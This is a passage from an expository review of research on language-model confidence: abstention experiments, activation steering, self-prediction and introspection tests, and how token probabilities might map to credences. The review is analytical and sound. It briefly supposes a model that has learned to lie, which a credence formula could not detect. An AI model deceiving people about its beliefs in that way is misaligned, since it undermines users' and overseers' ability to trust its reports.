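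In phase 1, the models had to choose an answer. The researchers recorded the output probability of the chosen option, after temperature scaling on a separate set of 1,000 questions. They also asked each model, in a separate prompt, how confident it was in its answer. In phase 2, they added a fifth option that let the model abstain. In phase 3, they repeated this with activation steering in Gemma 3 27B, and in phase 4 they told the models how confident they had to be to answer.

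The confidence measures came from phase 1, so the option to abstain could not have influenced them. The table shows the results of the first two phases. Accuracy on answered questions is calculated from the reported shares of right and wrong answers.

| | Accuracy, phase 1 | Abstained, phase 2 | Accuracy when answering, phase 2 | AUROC, output probability | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
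| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

All four models abstained more often on questions where their phase 1 confidence had been low. For GPT-4o, an increase of 0.1 in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. To test rival explanations, the researchers also measured each question's difficulty, its topics and wording, and how closely Wikipedia articles matched it. They based difficulty on how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly over 20 runs with the options in different orders. In GPT-4o, confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these factors. The model was therefore not just avoiding questions that are hard in general, which was one of the rival explanations for good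 self-evaluation.

Confidence was the best predictor of GPT-4o's abstentions but not a very precise one. On its own, it had a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.106, on a scale where 0 means a predictor does not help and values approach 1 for one that predicts every decision. Abstaining also improved accuracy only modestly. If GPT-4o had stuck to its phase 1 answers, it would have been right on roughly 60% of the questions it declined.

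The prompt is probably part of the explanation. It told the models to be very careful and to choose the fifth option if they saw no "clearly correct answer", because it was "better to be safe than sorry". It also warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. Kumaran and colleagues call this free abstention, but while the prompt gave no numerical threshold, it did tell the models when to abstain. The results therefore show that models can use confidence to follow an instruction to be cautious, but not that they would abstain without one.

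The researchers also tested a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but excluded it because it abstained on only 4% of the questions, so it would have been hard to measure what predicted its abstentions. The finding therefore applies only to models that respond to this kind of prompt, and a model can have a usable confidence signal and still answer almost every question.

Phase 4 tested whether the models could apply a stated threshold. The prompt told them to estimate privately how likely their answer was to be right and to abstain if the figure was below a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. A model that did this exactly would be equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence equalled the threshold. When confidence, measured by calibrated output probability, was 80%, DeepSeek was equally likely to do either at a threshold of about 76%, Qwen at about 67%, Gemma at about 54% and GPT-4o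 at about 46%. At that confidence, GPT-4o would abstain more often than not if told to answer whenever it was more than 50% sure.

Higher thresholds made every model abstain more, and confidence still predicted which questions each model declined. In GPT-4o, threshold and confidence had about equally strong effects. The models were therefore combining the instruction with some internal signal, although most did not weigh the two as the instruction required. The thresholds initially had almost no effect on Gemma. The researchers wrote 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. Thirteen of the 20 produced abstention rates above 80% at that threshold, so the effect was not limited to one wording, though it still depended on the wording.

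### What stated confidence adds

Stated confidence also helped predict when the models would abstain, even after the researchers controlled for output probability, question difficulty and the other measures. Adding it improved the prediction for all four models in both phase 2 and phase 4, although the improvement for DeepSeek in phase 4 was tiny. For GPT-4o in phase 2, it raised the pseudo-$R^2$ from 0.153 to 0.215. Stated confidence correlated only moderately with calibrated output probability, between 0.32 and 0.43.

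This is surprising because stated confidence was much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of at most 0.60. Kumaran and colleagues explain it with a second-order signal. The model has to evaluate its own answer to state its confidence, and the same evaluation may influence whether it answers at all. They say that the pattern is consistent with this interpretation but does not prove it.

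The rating and the decision may also both reflect how readily the model commits to an answer. A question on an unfamiliar-sounding subject might make a model both rate its answer lower and abstain, whether or not the answer is correct. This would fit the earlier result from *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, a separate paper by Kumaran alone. It would also explain how the rating could predict abstention well despite predicting accuracy poorly. The extra signal would support a second-order account of error detection only if it helped the model decline questions it would have answered wrongly, rather than just predicting which questions it declines.

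This evidence is correlational. The models did not state their confidence before deciding whether to abstain, and the researchers did not vary stated confidence on its own to see whether abstention changed.

### Did steering change confidence or the urge to abstain?

In Phase 3, the researchers looked for causal evidence by steering Gemma at the last token before its answer on 500 new questions. Without steering, it abstained on 28.2% of them. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence reduced it to 7.0%.

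The size of the effect is impressive, but its interpretation depends on how the researchers built the steering vector. They used activations from phase 2, when Gemma already had the option to abstain, and ranked questions by the margin

$$m = \max(C_1, C_2, C_3, C_4) - C_{\text{abstain}}$$

where each $C$ is the calibrated probability of an option. The vector is the difference between the average activations for 25 questions with a high margin and 25 with a low one. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly. In the high-margin group, the chosen answer had an average probability of 0.64 and abstaining had 0.12. In the low-margin group, the figures were 0.29 and 0.27, so Gemma had come close to abstaining.

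The two groups therefore differ both in how sure Gemma was of its answer and in how strongly it leaned towards abstaining. A vector that captured only the second difference would also change how often the model abstained. Kumaran and colleagues chose phase 2 activations because steering vectors should come from the situation in which researchers apply them. But this choice makes it hard to tell whether the vector works through confidence or only through the leaning towards abstaining.

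Their mediation analysis was an attempt to find out how steering had its effect. It divides the effect among different routes:

$$c = c' + a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2$$

Here $c$ is the total effect of steering on abstention. The product $a_1 b_1$ is the effect through a shift of probability from abstaining to the answer options, where $a_1$ is how much steering causes this shift and $b_1$ is how much the shift changes abstention. The product $a_2 b_2$ is the effect through a change in policy, which makes the model more or less likely to abstain at the same confidence in its best answer. The direct effect, $c'$, is the remainder.

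The shift in probability accounted for 67.1% of the total effect and the change in policy for 26.2%. Controlling for question difficulty barely changed the result. In this kind of analysis the parts need not add up to the total, so these shares do not leave only 7% for everything else. The direct effect was −0.32, compared with a total effect of −0.82.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that steering worked mainly by changing confidence. But they measured the shift in probability as the change in $m$, which includes the probability of abstaining. In this experiment, Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained whenever $m$ was negative. Anything that made it abstain less had to raise $m$ on some questions. The shift in $m$ would therefore almost inevitably explain much of the effect, whether the vector changed Gemma's confidence in its answers or only its inclination to abstain.

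An example with Gemma's average figures shows the problem. Without steering, the best answer had a probability of 0.37, abstaining had 0.25, and the other three answers shared the remaining 0.38. Suppose that steering only makes abstaining less attractive and reduces its probability to 0.10. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so if the four answers keep their proportions, the best answer rises to

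$$0.37 \times \frac{0.90}{0.75} \approx 0.44$$

The margin grows from 0.12 to 0.34. The analysis would count this as a shift of confidence towards the answers, and some of it might also appear as a change in policy. But Gemma's confidence in its best answer relative to the other three would be unchanged, because that answer would have 49% of the probability among the four both before and after steering. For the same reason, we learn little from the fact that confidence in the best answer rose when the probability of abstaining fell.

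Another result from the same paper supports this worry. The researchers trained a probe on Gemma's activations from just before it answered in phase 1, when it could not abstain. The activations contained information about both output probability and stated confidence, but they also predicted which questions Gemma would decline in phase 2 after the researchers controlled for both measures (AUROC 0.77). Controlling for the full set of probabilities over the four answers, or for the difficulty and topic of the question, reduced this only to 0.75. So the activations contain something that predicts abstention beyond what the confidence measures capture. Kumaran and colleagues do not identify it, but it was not hidden knowledge of the right answer, because the activations' extra information about correctness, beyond the two measures, did not help to predict abstention (AUROC 0.51). A vector built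 from the margin between answering and abstaining could easily have picked it up.

The mediation analysis therefore does not establish what the vector changed. The best evidence that confidence guides abstention is still that confidence in phase 1 predicts abstention in phase 2, because the output probabilities in phase 1 could not include a probability of abstaining. Steering also shows that some activation related to confidence or caution has a strong causal effect on abstention.

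The line-break experiments suggest a way to separate confidence from caution. Researchers could build a vector from Gemma's confidence ratings, using prompts that never mention abstaining, and add it when the model has the option to decline. They would then need to measure both how often the model abstains and the best answer's share of the probability among the four answers. If abstention changed but that share didn't, the vector would be changing Gemma's caution, even though it was built from confidence ratings.

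## Whether self-evaluation is introspection

A model that declines to say who directed an obscure film may have tried to retrieve a name and failed, or it may have learned that it often answers questions about obscure films incorrectly. Confidence based on the failed retrieval would be a kind of introspection, because only the model is in a position to register the failure. But anyone who reads the question can see that the film is obscure, so confidence based on that would be an ordinary judgement about the question.

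Philosophers call this special position privileged access. A model has it if it can use information about its own states that nobody could get from its input or behaviour. This definition needs a qualification, because anyone with a copy of the model's weights could run the same input and get the same activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites a criterion by Song and colleagues (2025) that allows for this by requiring the model's report to be more reliable than any a third party could produce with the same amount of computation or less.

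The usual test for introspection has two models predict the behaviour of one of them, the target. Both train on the same record of that behaviour, for instance which questions the target got right. If the target predicts itself better than the other model does, the shared record and the wording of the questions cannot explain the difference.

### Predicting one's own right answers

Kadavath and colleagues ran an early version of this test to see whether P(IK) measures more than general difficulty. They used two 12-billion-parameter base models, A and B, with the same architecture. One had trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, the other on a single copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. After each model had learned to predict its own success at trivia, the researchers looked at the test questions that only one model got right.

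On the 650 questions that only A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On the 826 that only B got right, A's was 0.408 and B's was 0.477. If P(IK) had measured only how hard a question was in general, both models would have had the same average on each set. But each model had trained on its own record of right and wrong answers, so it might have learned which topics it did well on, which an outsider with the same record could also have learned.

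In a further experiment, the researchers therefore trained both models on A's record and, separately, both on B's. B predicted B's success better than A did, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846. But both models predicted A's success equally well, at 0.863. Perhaps B was just the better predictor. We can separate that possibility from a real self-advantage by averaging over both targets:

$$\text{self-advantage} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(s_{AA} - s_{BA}) + (s_{BB} - s_{AB})\bigr]$$

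Here $s_{BA}$ is the AUROC of model B when it predicts model A, and the other terms are defined the same way. If B is better than A by the same amount on both targets, that amount lowers the first bracket and raises the second, so it cancels out. For these two models the self-advantage is 0.013.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with newer models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. Their main test used MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Given only the question, Llama 3 70B was 77.6% accurate at predicting whether it would answer correctly, and Qwen2.5 72B was 78.2% accurate at predicting the same thing about Llama. But Llama got about 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting a right answer would have done as well. The AUROCs are more informative. The last column of the table is calculated from the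 published figures using the formula above.

| Models A and B | Predicting A: by A, by B | Predicting B: by B, by A | Self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues' 12B models, question only | 0.863, 0.863 | 0.872, 0.846 | 0.013 |
| Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B, question only | 0.763, 0.732 | 0.747, 0.753 | 0.013 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, question only | 0.730, 0.737 | 0.728, 0.703 | 0.009 |
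| Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B, question only | 0.719, 0.751 | 0.756, 0.714 | 0.005 |
| Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B, with the answer | 0.838, 0.784 | 0.788, 0.875 | −0.017 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with the answer | 0.791, 0.790 | 0.775, 0.804 | −0.014 |

When the predictor sees only the question, the self-advantage is positive but tiny in every row, and may be no larger than the sampling error. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness.

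When the predictor also sees the target's answer, the self-advantage disappears. Qwen2.5 72B was much better than Llama at spotting Llama's mistakes, which makes sense because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly. Having written an answer may even make a model worse at judging it. In a test without any training, Qwen3 8B predicted its own correctness with an AUROC of 0.794, but predicted the correctness of each of four other models better, with AUROCs of 0.819 to 0.844.

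Xiao and colleagues also trained a single copy of Qwen3 8B on the records of eight models, including its own. This copy predicted its own correctness better than a copy trained only on its own record (0.867 against 0.835). It had about eight times as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show that other models' records are as useful as its own. But most of the information it needed to predict its own success was evidently available from outside the model.

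### Where models disagree

Two models of similar ability mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, which could hide a real advantage that a model has in predicting its own success. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that their models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Information in an outside model about its own success would therefore usually predict the target model's success too.

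They trained probes to predict whether a target model would answer correctly, using either the target's activations or another model's activations on the same question. The main targets were Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. On the full test sets, the target's own activations gave no consistent advantage. They then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. Each model's own activations predicted its success better than the other models' activations did on all three sets of factual questions, but not in mathematics.

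The factual advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew towards the end of the network, as expected if it came from retrieving a stored fact. A reader can usually tell from a maths problem whether it is hard, but can't tell from a question about a minor historical figure whether a particular model has stored the answer.

However, the effect is very small. In an analysis that added a 32-billion-parameter model as another outside predictor, the advantage for the three smaller models was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC. The accompanying percentages imply that the models' own probes had AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.58 on these questions, close to chance. The selection of questions also exaggerates the gap. The target is wrong whenever the outside model is right, so any signal of the outside model's own success in its activations would mispredict the target's. This distortion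 could happen only if models carry some information specific to themselves, so the result still supports the existence of such information. It doesn't show that a model uses the information when it states its confidence, because the researchers extracted it with a probe.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

The clearest evidence of privileged access comes from a task that doesn't depend on whether the model's replies are true. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own replies. For example, a model had to predict the second character of its reply if a user asked it to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the right prediction was "u". The models had to predict without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers tested them on kinds of prompt not used in training.

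Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy. GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted Llama's behaviour with only 31.8% accuracy, although it was the more capable model. Similarly, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. More data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. Further training on replies from a Claude model changed GPT-4o's behaviour, but did not retrain its self-predictions. Those predictions then matched its new behaviour (35.4%) more often than its old behaviour (21.7%).

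One result bears directly on confidence, because it shows that Llama's predictions contained information about how spread out its own answers would be. The training used only each model's most likely reply, which contains no information about how likely the alternatives were. Yet when Llama predicted the second letter of an animal it would name, the probabilities of its predictions were close to the frequencies of its actual replies. The average gap was 8.7 percentage points, compared with 21.3 for GPT-4o trained to predict Llama.

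Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, computing the reply it would give and then working out the property. A model could predict its success at trivia similarly, by computing its answer and measuring how strongly it favours that answer. But this would only give it access to what it will say. Whether the answer is correct depends, as Binder and colleagues point out, on a truth the model can't access directly. This fits Yax and colleagues' finding that, on unfamiliar topics, trained predictions follow how concentrated a model's answers are. It may also explain why self-advantages are large for behaviour and tiny for correctness.

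Models' advantage in predicting their own behaviour also has limits. They could not predict properties of long replies, such as the main character of a story they would write, perhaps because a network cannot simulate a whole story before writing the first word. They also had no advantage in predicting whether hints or follow-up questions would sway them. On this task, Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

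Later tests have mostly found no advantage:

- Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, asked 21 open models about grammar and word prediction. A model's replies did not match its own output probabilities better than they matched those of a very similar model.
- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge claims about how their answers would change if the prompt changed. Each model did as well on the other as on itself.
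- *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models their own measured history and asked them to predict their behaviour on new evaluations. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with the results. Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same histories as an outside analyst, reached 0.28.

In tests of privileged access, models have had the clearest advantage in predicting their own short replies when these differ from model to model, and little or none where the outcome depends on the question or the world. The results are therefore less contradictory than the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests by calling them mixed.

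### Monkeys that decline a memory test

Psychologists have had a similar argument about animals. In *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (2001), Robert Hampton showed monkeys an image and, after a delay, let them choose on some trials whether to take a memory test and made them take it on others. They got a favourite food for picking out the image they had seen, nothing for a wrong choice, and always a less attractive food for declining the test. The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take, so they were declining at least some of the tests they would have failed.

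In many experiments of this kind, an animal can see the difficult item while it decides. An animal that has to judge whether a patch of dots is dense or sparse, and can decline to answer, may learn that it does better by declining when the density is medium, just as a model may learn that it often gets questions about obscure films wrong. The animal would then be using a cue in the picture and would need no information about its own state.

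Hampton's monkeys had to choose whether to take the test before its images appeared, so they could not see how hard it would be. On some trials he showed no image at the start, and the monkeys declined more often. The missing image may itself have been a cue, but that does not explain why, on ordinary trials, the monkeys did better when they had chosen the test. Researchers can also check whether declining carries over to a new task, since a response to a cue tied to one set of pictures should not carry over.

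A similar experiment with a language model would keep the question the same and change only what the model knows. Park and colleagues' test with invented facts came close, but the model might merely have recognised the questions it had studied. A stricter design would show the model every question equally often but give the correct answers to only half of them.

Ruling out visible cues does not establish introspection. In 2008, the philosopher Peter Carruthers argued that results like these have a first-order explanation. A monkey with a weak memory of the image might find the test less attractive without thinking about its memory at all. Singh and colleagues write that progress in this debate required neural as well as behavioural evidence, and cite Kepecs and colleagues (2008), who recorded from rats' brains as the rats made decisions.

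### Two conditions for introspection

Singh and colleagues draw two conditions from that debate, privileged access and second-order computation. The first requires a test that a model cannot solve from cues in its input. The second requires the model's report to come from a state that represents something about another of its states, such as "I produced my answer by guessing".

They argue that privileged access is not enough for introspection, because everything a language model does depends on its internal states. A model that classifies a film review as positive is reading out its own activations, but nobody would say it is introspecting. Likewise, a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. Such a rule might be very reliable without representing the activations as its own.

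By this standard, the line-break experiments show that Gemma's stated confidence depends on an internal state, but not that Gemma represents that state. Replacing the activations behind a film-review rating would presumably change that rating too.

Singh and colleagues then re-examined two kinds of experiment that others had taken as evidence of introspection. In one, researchers derive labels from a model's activations, put labelled examples in a prompt, and ask the model to label new cases. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) did this with short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions. Their labels tended to match the ethical content of the descriptions, so a model could have learned them from the text alone. When Singh and colleagues built labels that did not correlate with the content, accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always choosing the more common label.

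That control is demanding because it requires the model to report an arbitrary pattern in its activations. A person who introspects well might be unable to report an arbitrary pattern of neural firing. The drop shows that the original success did not require introspection, but it is weak evidence that the model has no access to its states.

A related experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) concerns confidence more directly. They gave models false statements, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and measured how strongly the network favoured the stored answer and the false one. The models then had to predict from examples whether each strength was in the low, middle or high group. Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time about the stored answer and 42% about the false one. Singh and colleagues trained probes only on the initial representations of two names, such as "France"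 and "Rome", before the network had processed them in context. These probes were right 57% of the time about the stored answer and 50% about the false one. Singh and colleagues suggest that the probes picked up something simple, such as how common the names are.

The comparison shows that the models could have relied on the names, but not that they did, since the probes could learn from up to 450 examples while the models had 30 in their prompts. That possibility is enough to support Singh and colleagues' conclusion that the experiment fails to establish privileged access.

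### Noticing an injected concept

The other kind of experiment creates an internal state that the input does not explain. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised it in 2025 and describes it in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He added the activation pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The model succeeded only if it reported the injection and named the concept. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time and almost never reported an injection when there was none.

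Singh and colleagues accept that this test satisfies the condition of privileged access, but object that a model might detect only that something is unusual. They added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept, but nothing was injected into its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed the original test, often reported an injected thought on these trials. Even when the models could also answer "textual manipulation", they could not reliably distinguish it from an injected thought.

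This is a good objection to the claim that models recognize injections as injections, but it does not rule out introspection. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from. A person can notice a song in their head without knowing whether they heard it that morning. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) raise a stronger objection. They found that open models could detect an anomaly but not identify the concept. Rivera and Africa (2026) trained models to do both, with 95.5% detection and 71.2% identification on new concepts, but the training may have created the ability rather than revealed it.

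The most relevant result for confidence may come from *Latent Introspection* (2026), which found that the output probabilities of an open Qwen model with 32 billion parameters showed signs of an injected concept even when the model's sampled replies denied it. A model's written reports can therefore leave out information that its output probabilities contain, as the stated confidence of small models often does. But injected concepts are a poor proxy for uncertainty, because a model could detect an injected thought about bread and still be unable to tell a fact it remembers from a guess.

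### Credence without introspection

The evidence that models introspect on their confidence is weak, but attributing a credence to a model does not depend on whether it introspects. A credence that Fincher directed *Fight Club* is about Fincher and the film. Introspection would give the model a further belief, about its own credence. If having a credence required a belief about that credence, that belief would require another belief about it, and so on without end.

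The debate about monkeys supports this separation. Carruthers explains their behavior without assuming that they think about their memories, but he still relies on something that comes in degrees, such as a weak memory or belief that makes the test less attractive. A monkey cannot say that it is 60% sure, but its choices between a risky reward and a certain one can be evidence of how sure it is.

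Even a sincere report of confidence need not involve looking inward. Singh and colleagues mention the philosopher Alex Byrne's (2018) view that people answer "do I believe this?" by considering whether it is true. Someone who wants to know how sure they are about Fincher can think about the film and its director. On this view, it is not surprising that a stronger model can judge a weaker model's answers better than the weaker model can. A film historian could also judge most people's answers about films better than they could themselves, but that wouldn't mean those people have no degrees of belief.

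General difficulty is still a problem for the case for credence, but for a different reason. If the model's confidence reflects only that it answers most questions about famous films correctly, its state is not about Fincher. It would give "David Fincher" and "Sofia Coppola" the same confidence, since the question is the same. To rule this out, researchers need to show that confidence differs appropriately between answers to the same question. P(True) can show such a difference, but P(IK) cannot. This test does not require the model to predict itself better than an outsider does.

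Introspection matters more for what we can learn from a model's reports. If the "95%" comes mostly from a habit of sounding sure, the model might have a credence that its report does not reflect. Anthropic's standard is that Claude should convey its beliefs with the confidence it actually has. This requires the written figure to depend on the state that guides the model's other choices. The model could meet that standard without representing the state as its own, as long as that state reliably produced both the figure and the choices.

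## Whether a model's confidence is a degree of belief

If one state reliably produced both the confidence a model writes and the choices it makes, that state would be a good candidate for a credence, or degree of belief. Keeling and Street argued in 2024 that researchers who attribute credences to models mean it literally. They thought it plausible that models have credences, but found the evidence inconclusive. They also argued that even if models do have credences, the usual measures may not track them, in which case published attributions are generally false.

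An attribution of confidence is easier to get wrong if it is meant literally. If "the model is 95% confident" were shorthand for an output probability, it would be true whenever the researcher had read the number correctly. Taken literally, it means that the model has a credence, the same kind of state that people have. It would then be false if the model had no credences, or only had states that resembled them in some respects.

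Their caution is not a general scepticism about AI minds. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues (2025) later criticised arguments meant to debunk the attribution of mental states to AI systems.

### Measuring a credence and eliciting a number

A measurement is of a quantity that already exists, and it can get that quantity wrong. A researcher who only elicits a number from a model has no such quantity to get wrong. Suppose an engineer rescales a model's confidence figures, and the one for "David Fincher" drops from 95% to 84%. To get a useful number, she only has to check which figure better matches the model's track record. Measuring a credence also requires her to find out which figure is closer to how sure the model is, and she can't learn that from the record.

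The standard behaviourist way to measure credences is to offer choices. For example, a person chooses between getting a dollar if Fincher directed *Fight Club* and getting a dollar if a ball drawn from an urn is red. If they choose the film when 80 of the 100 balls are red but the urn when 90 are, their credence that Fincher directed the film is between 0.80 and 0.90. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in the 1950s that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, such as transitivity, exactly one set of credences represents them as maximising expected utility. Mentalists can use the same method, but they treat the choices only as evidence of an underlying state.

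### From token probabilities to credences

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, so we need a rule, called a bridge principle, to infer its credence in a proposition from those probabilities. Keeling and Street consider three such principles.

Suppose a researcher asks a model "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and the model assigns a probability of 0.70 to "Yes". It assigns 0.06 to other affirmations, such as "Sure" and "Absolutely", 0.12 to "Probably", 0.08 to "No" and other denials, and 0.04 to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle".

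| Bridge principle | Calculation | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Simple: the probability of "Yes" | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Additive: the probability of all affirmations | 0.70 + 0.06 | 0.76 |
| Normalised: affirmations as a share of affirmations and denials | 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.08) | 0.90 |

The simple principle would make a model look doubtful just because it tends to say "Absolutely". The additive principle fixes that but lets irrelevant tokens lower the credence. If we treat denials the same way, the model has a credence of 0.76 that Fincher directed the film and 0.08 that he didn't, which leaves 0.16 unaccounted for. The normalised principle removes this gap by counting only affirmations and denials.

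None of the three accounts for "Probably", which neither affirms nor denies but is clearly relevant to how sure the model is. Keeling and Street point out that there is no obvious way to combine the probability of the word with the degree of confidence it expresses. We could count "Probably" as three quarters of a "Yes", which would give (0.76 + 0.09) / 0.96 ≈ 0.89. But then a model that always said "Probably" would have the same credence as one that said "Yes" three times in four and "No" otherwise. Perhaps the two models are equally sure, but we would be assuming this without giving a reason.

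Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend the normalised formula. They call the idea behind it the Minimal Assent Connection. A model's credence in a proposition $p$ is

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

where $as(p)$ is the total probability of all the ways of assenting to the question "Is it the case that $p$?", including whole phrases such as "I couldn't agree more", and $ds(p)$ is the total for all the ways of dissenting. In practice, they suggest, it may be enough to count only "yes" and "no". They prefer not to force the model to choose between two answers, as P(True) does, because that changes the text the model is responding to.

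On one view, the definition of a model's credence should exclude hedges. A speaker should say "I am certain" only if their credence is very high, so we should be able to ask whether a model's hedges match its credence. If hedges helped define the credence, the two would partly match automatically. On this view, "I am quite sure that Fincher directed it" combines an assent with a comment on the speaker's own state, and only the assent counts towards the credence.

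This is a good reason to keep hedges out of the definition, but leaving them out has an awkward consequence. A model might say "Probably" with a probability of 0.95, "Yes" with 0.009 and "No" with 0.001. The formula would give it a credence of 0.90, about the same as the model in the table, although it almost never gives a plain answer. Its credence would be determined by the ratio of the probabilities of two very unlikely words. That ratio might carry information, and researchers could check whether it predicts the model's choices, but the definition alone gives no reason to expect that it does.

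Hofweber and colleagues also say that their formula captures only revealed belief, and that it would fail for a model that had learned to lie. The formula therefore can't detect a credence that differs from what the model is disposed to say, and a mentalist thinks such differences are possible.

### Temperature, sampling and noise

Suppose now that "Yes" and "No" are the only possible replies and that "Yes" has a probability of 0.75 at a temperature of 1. The odds are 3 to 1. Changing the temperature to $T$ raises the odds to the power $1/T$:

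$$\frac{p_T}{1-p_T} = \left(\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}\right)^{1/T}$$

At a temperature of 0.5, the odds are 9 to 1, so "Yes" has a probability of 0.90. At a temperature of 2, they are about 1.73 to 1, and the probability is about 0.63. The weights are the same at every temperature. If the weights encode the credence, at most one of these probabilities can match it.

Restricting the draw to the most probable tokens can distort the frequencies of answers just as much. If the program drew only from the smallest set of tokens with a combined probability above 0.70, the model would answer "Yes" every time and seem completely certain. To avoid this, Keeling and Street propose drawing from all the tokens at the temperature used in training.

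Appealing to the training temperature works better for base models than for post-trained ones, whose output probabilities tend to be overconfident at that temperature. For a post-trained model, we can use the training temperature to identify which probabilities the training shaped, but this doesn't show that those probabilities became credences.

Another way to choose a temperature is to check whether the model's probabilities add up as probability theory requires. Suppose exactly one of three people directed a film. A researcher asks about each of them separately, and the model gives "Yes" probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 at a temperature of 1, which add up to 1 as they should. At a temperature of 0.5 they become 0.50, 0.155 and 0.059, for a total of 0.71. At a temperature of 2 they become 0.50, 0.396 and 0.333, for a total of 1.23. If one temperature made the probabilities add up correctly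 on many such questions, there would be a reason to prefer it that didn't depend on how often the model was right, but there may be no such temperature.

Comparing a model's confidence across yes/no questions is safer, because changing the temperature changes the exact figures but not their order. A model that is more confident about *Fight Club* than about an obscure film will be more confident about it at every temperature.

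A different objection to stated confidence is that the program picks the figure at random. Keeling and Street conclude that a single report therefore can't directly indicate a credence. They suggest using many reports, and add that people are probably similar, since someone who is about 95% sure might say anything from 93% to 97%.

Noise from random sampling is easier to deal with than human noise, because a person remembers their last answer, while a researcher can ask a model the same question in a hundred separate conversations. If the hundred reports have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, their average has a standard error of only 0.5 points. But averaging doesn't remove bias, so a model that tends to write high figures whatever the question would still have a high average after a thousand reports. The habitual overconfidence of many models is therefore a more serious problem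 for stated confidence than randomness.

### Many wordings, one number

A model can give "Yes" different output probabilities in response to "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", even though the two questions mean the same thing. A bridge principle has to specify a wording, and Keeling and Street object that any choice is arbitrary. The objection also applies to the Minimal Assent Connection, which uses the wording "Is it the case that $p$?" Keeling and Street say that one could pool the answers to many wordings, but they want an independent reason to think the pooled figure would reflect a credence.

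Smolin and Wilder offer a reason of this kind. They treat each of a model's answers as a noisy measurement of the hidden number they infer, $z$, which lies between 0 and 1. In their study, models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For each of 500 cases per subject, the researchers asked 16 questions in separate prompts. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision. For a decision between two actions, they assumed that

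$$\text{logit}\Pr(\text{act}) = \alpha + \beta\,\text{logit}(z)$$

where $\text{logit}(z) = \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted for each question. This restriction is important, because with no limits on how answers depend on it, a single number could encode any behaviour at all.

In the most capable models, the number inferred from one set of answers ranked the others correctly in 80–95% of comparisons and explained 60–90% of their variance. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions. Less capable models did much worse. The researchers also described the same decision in three ways. They told a model that it should act if the probability was above one third, that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or that it was betting at 2 to 1. A rational agent should treat these alike. In the most capable models, a rule fitted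 to two of the descriptions still predicted choices under the third.

Sensitivity to wording is therefore compatible with a stable underlying credence, at least in these models. But the prompts contained the relevant evidence, such as a patient's clinical details, so the results may not carry over to facts a model has to recall, like the director of a film.

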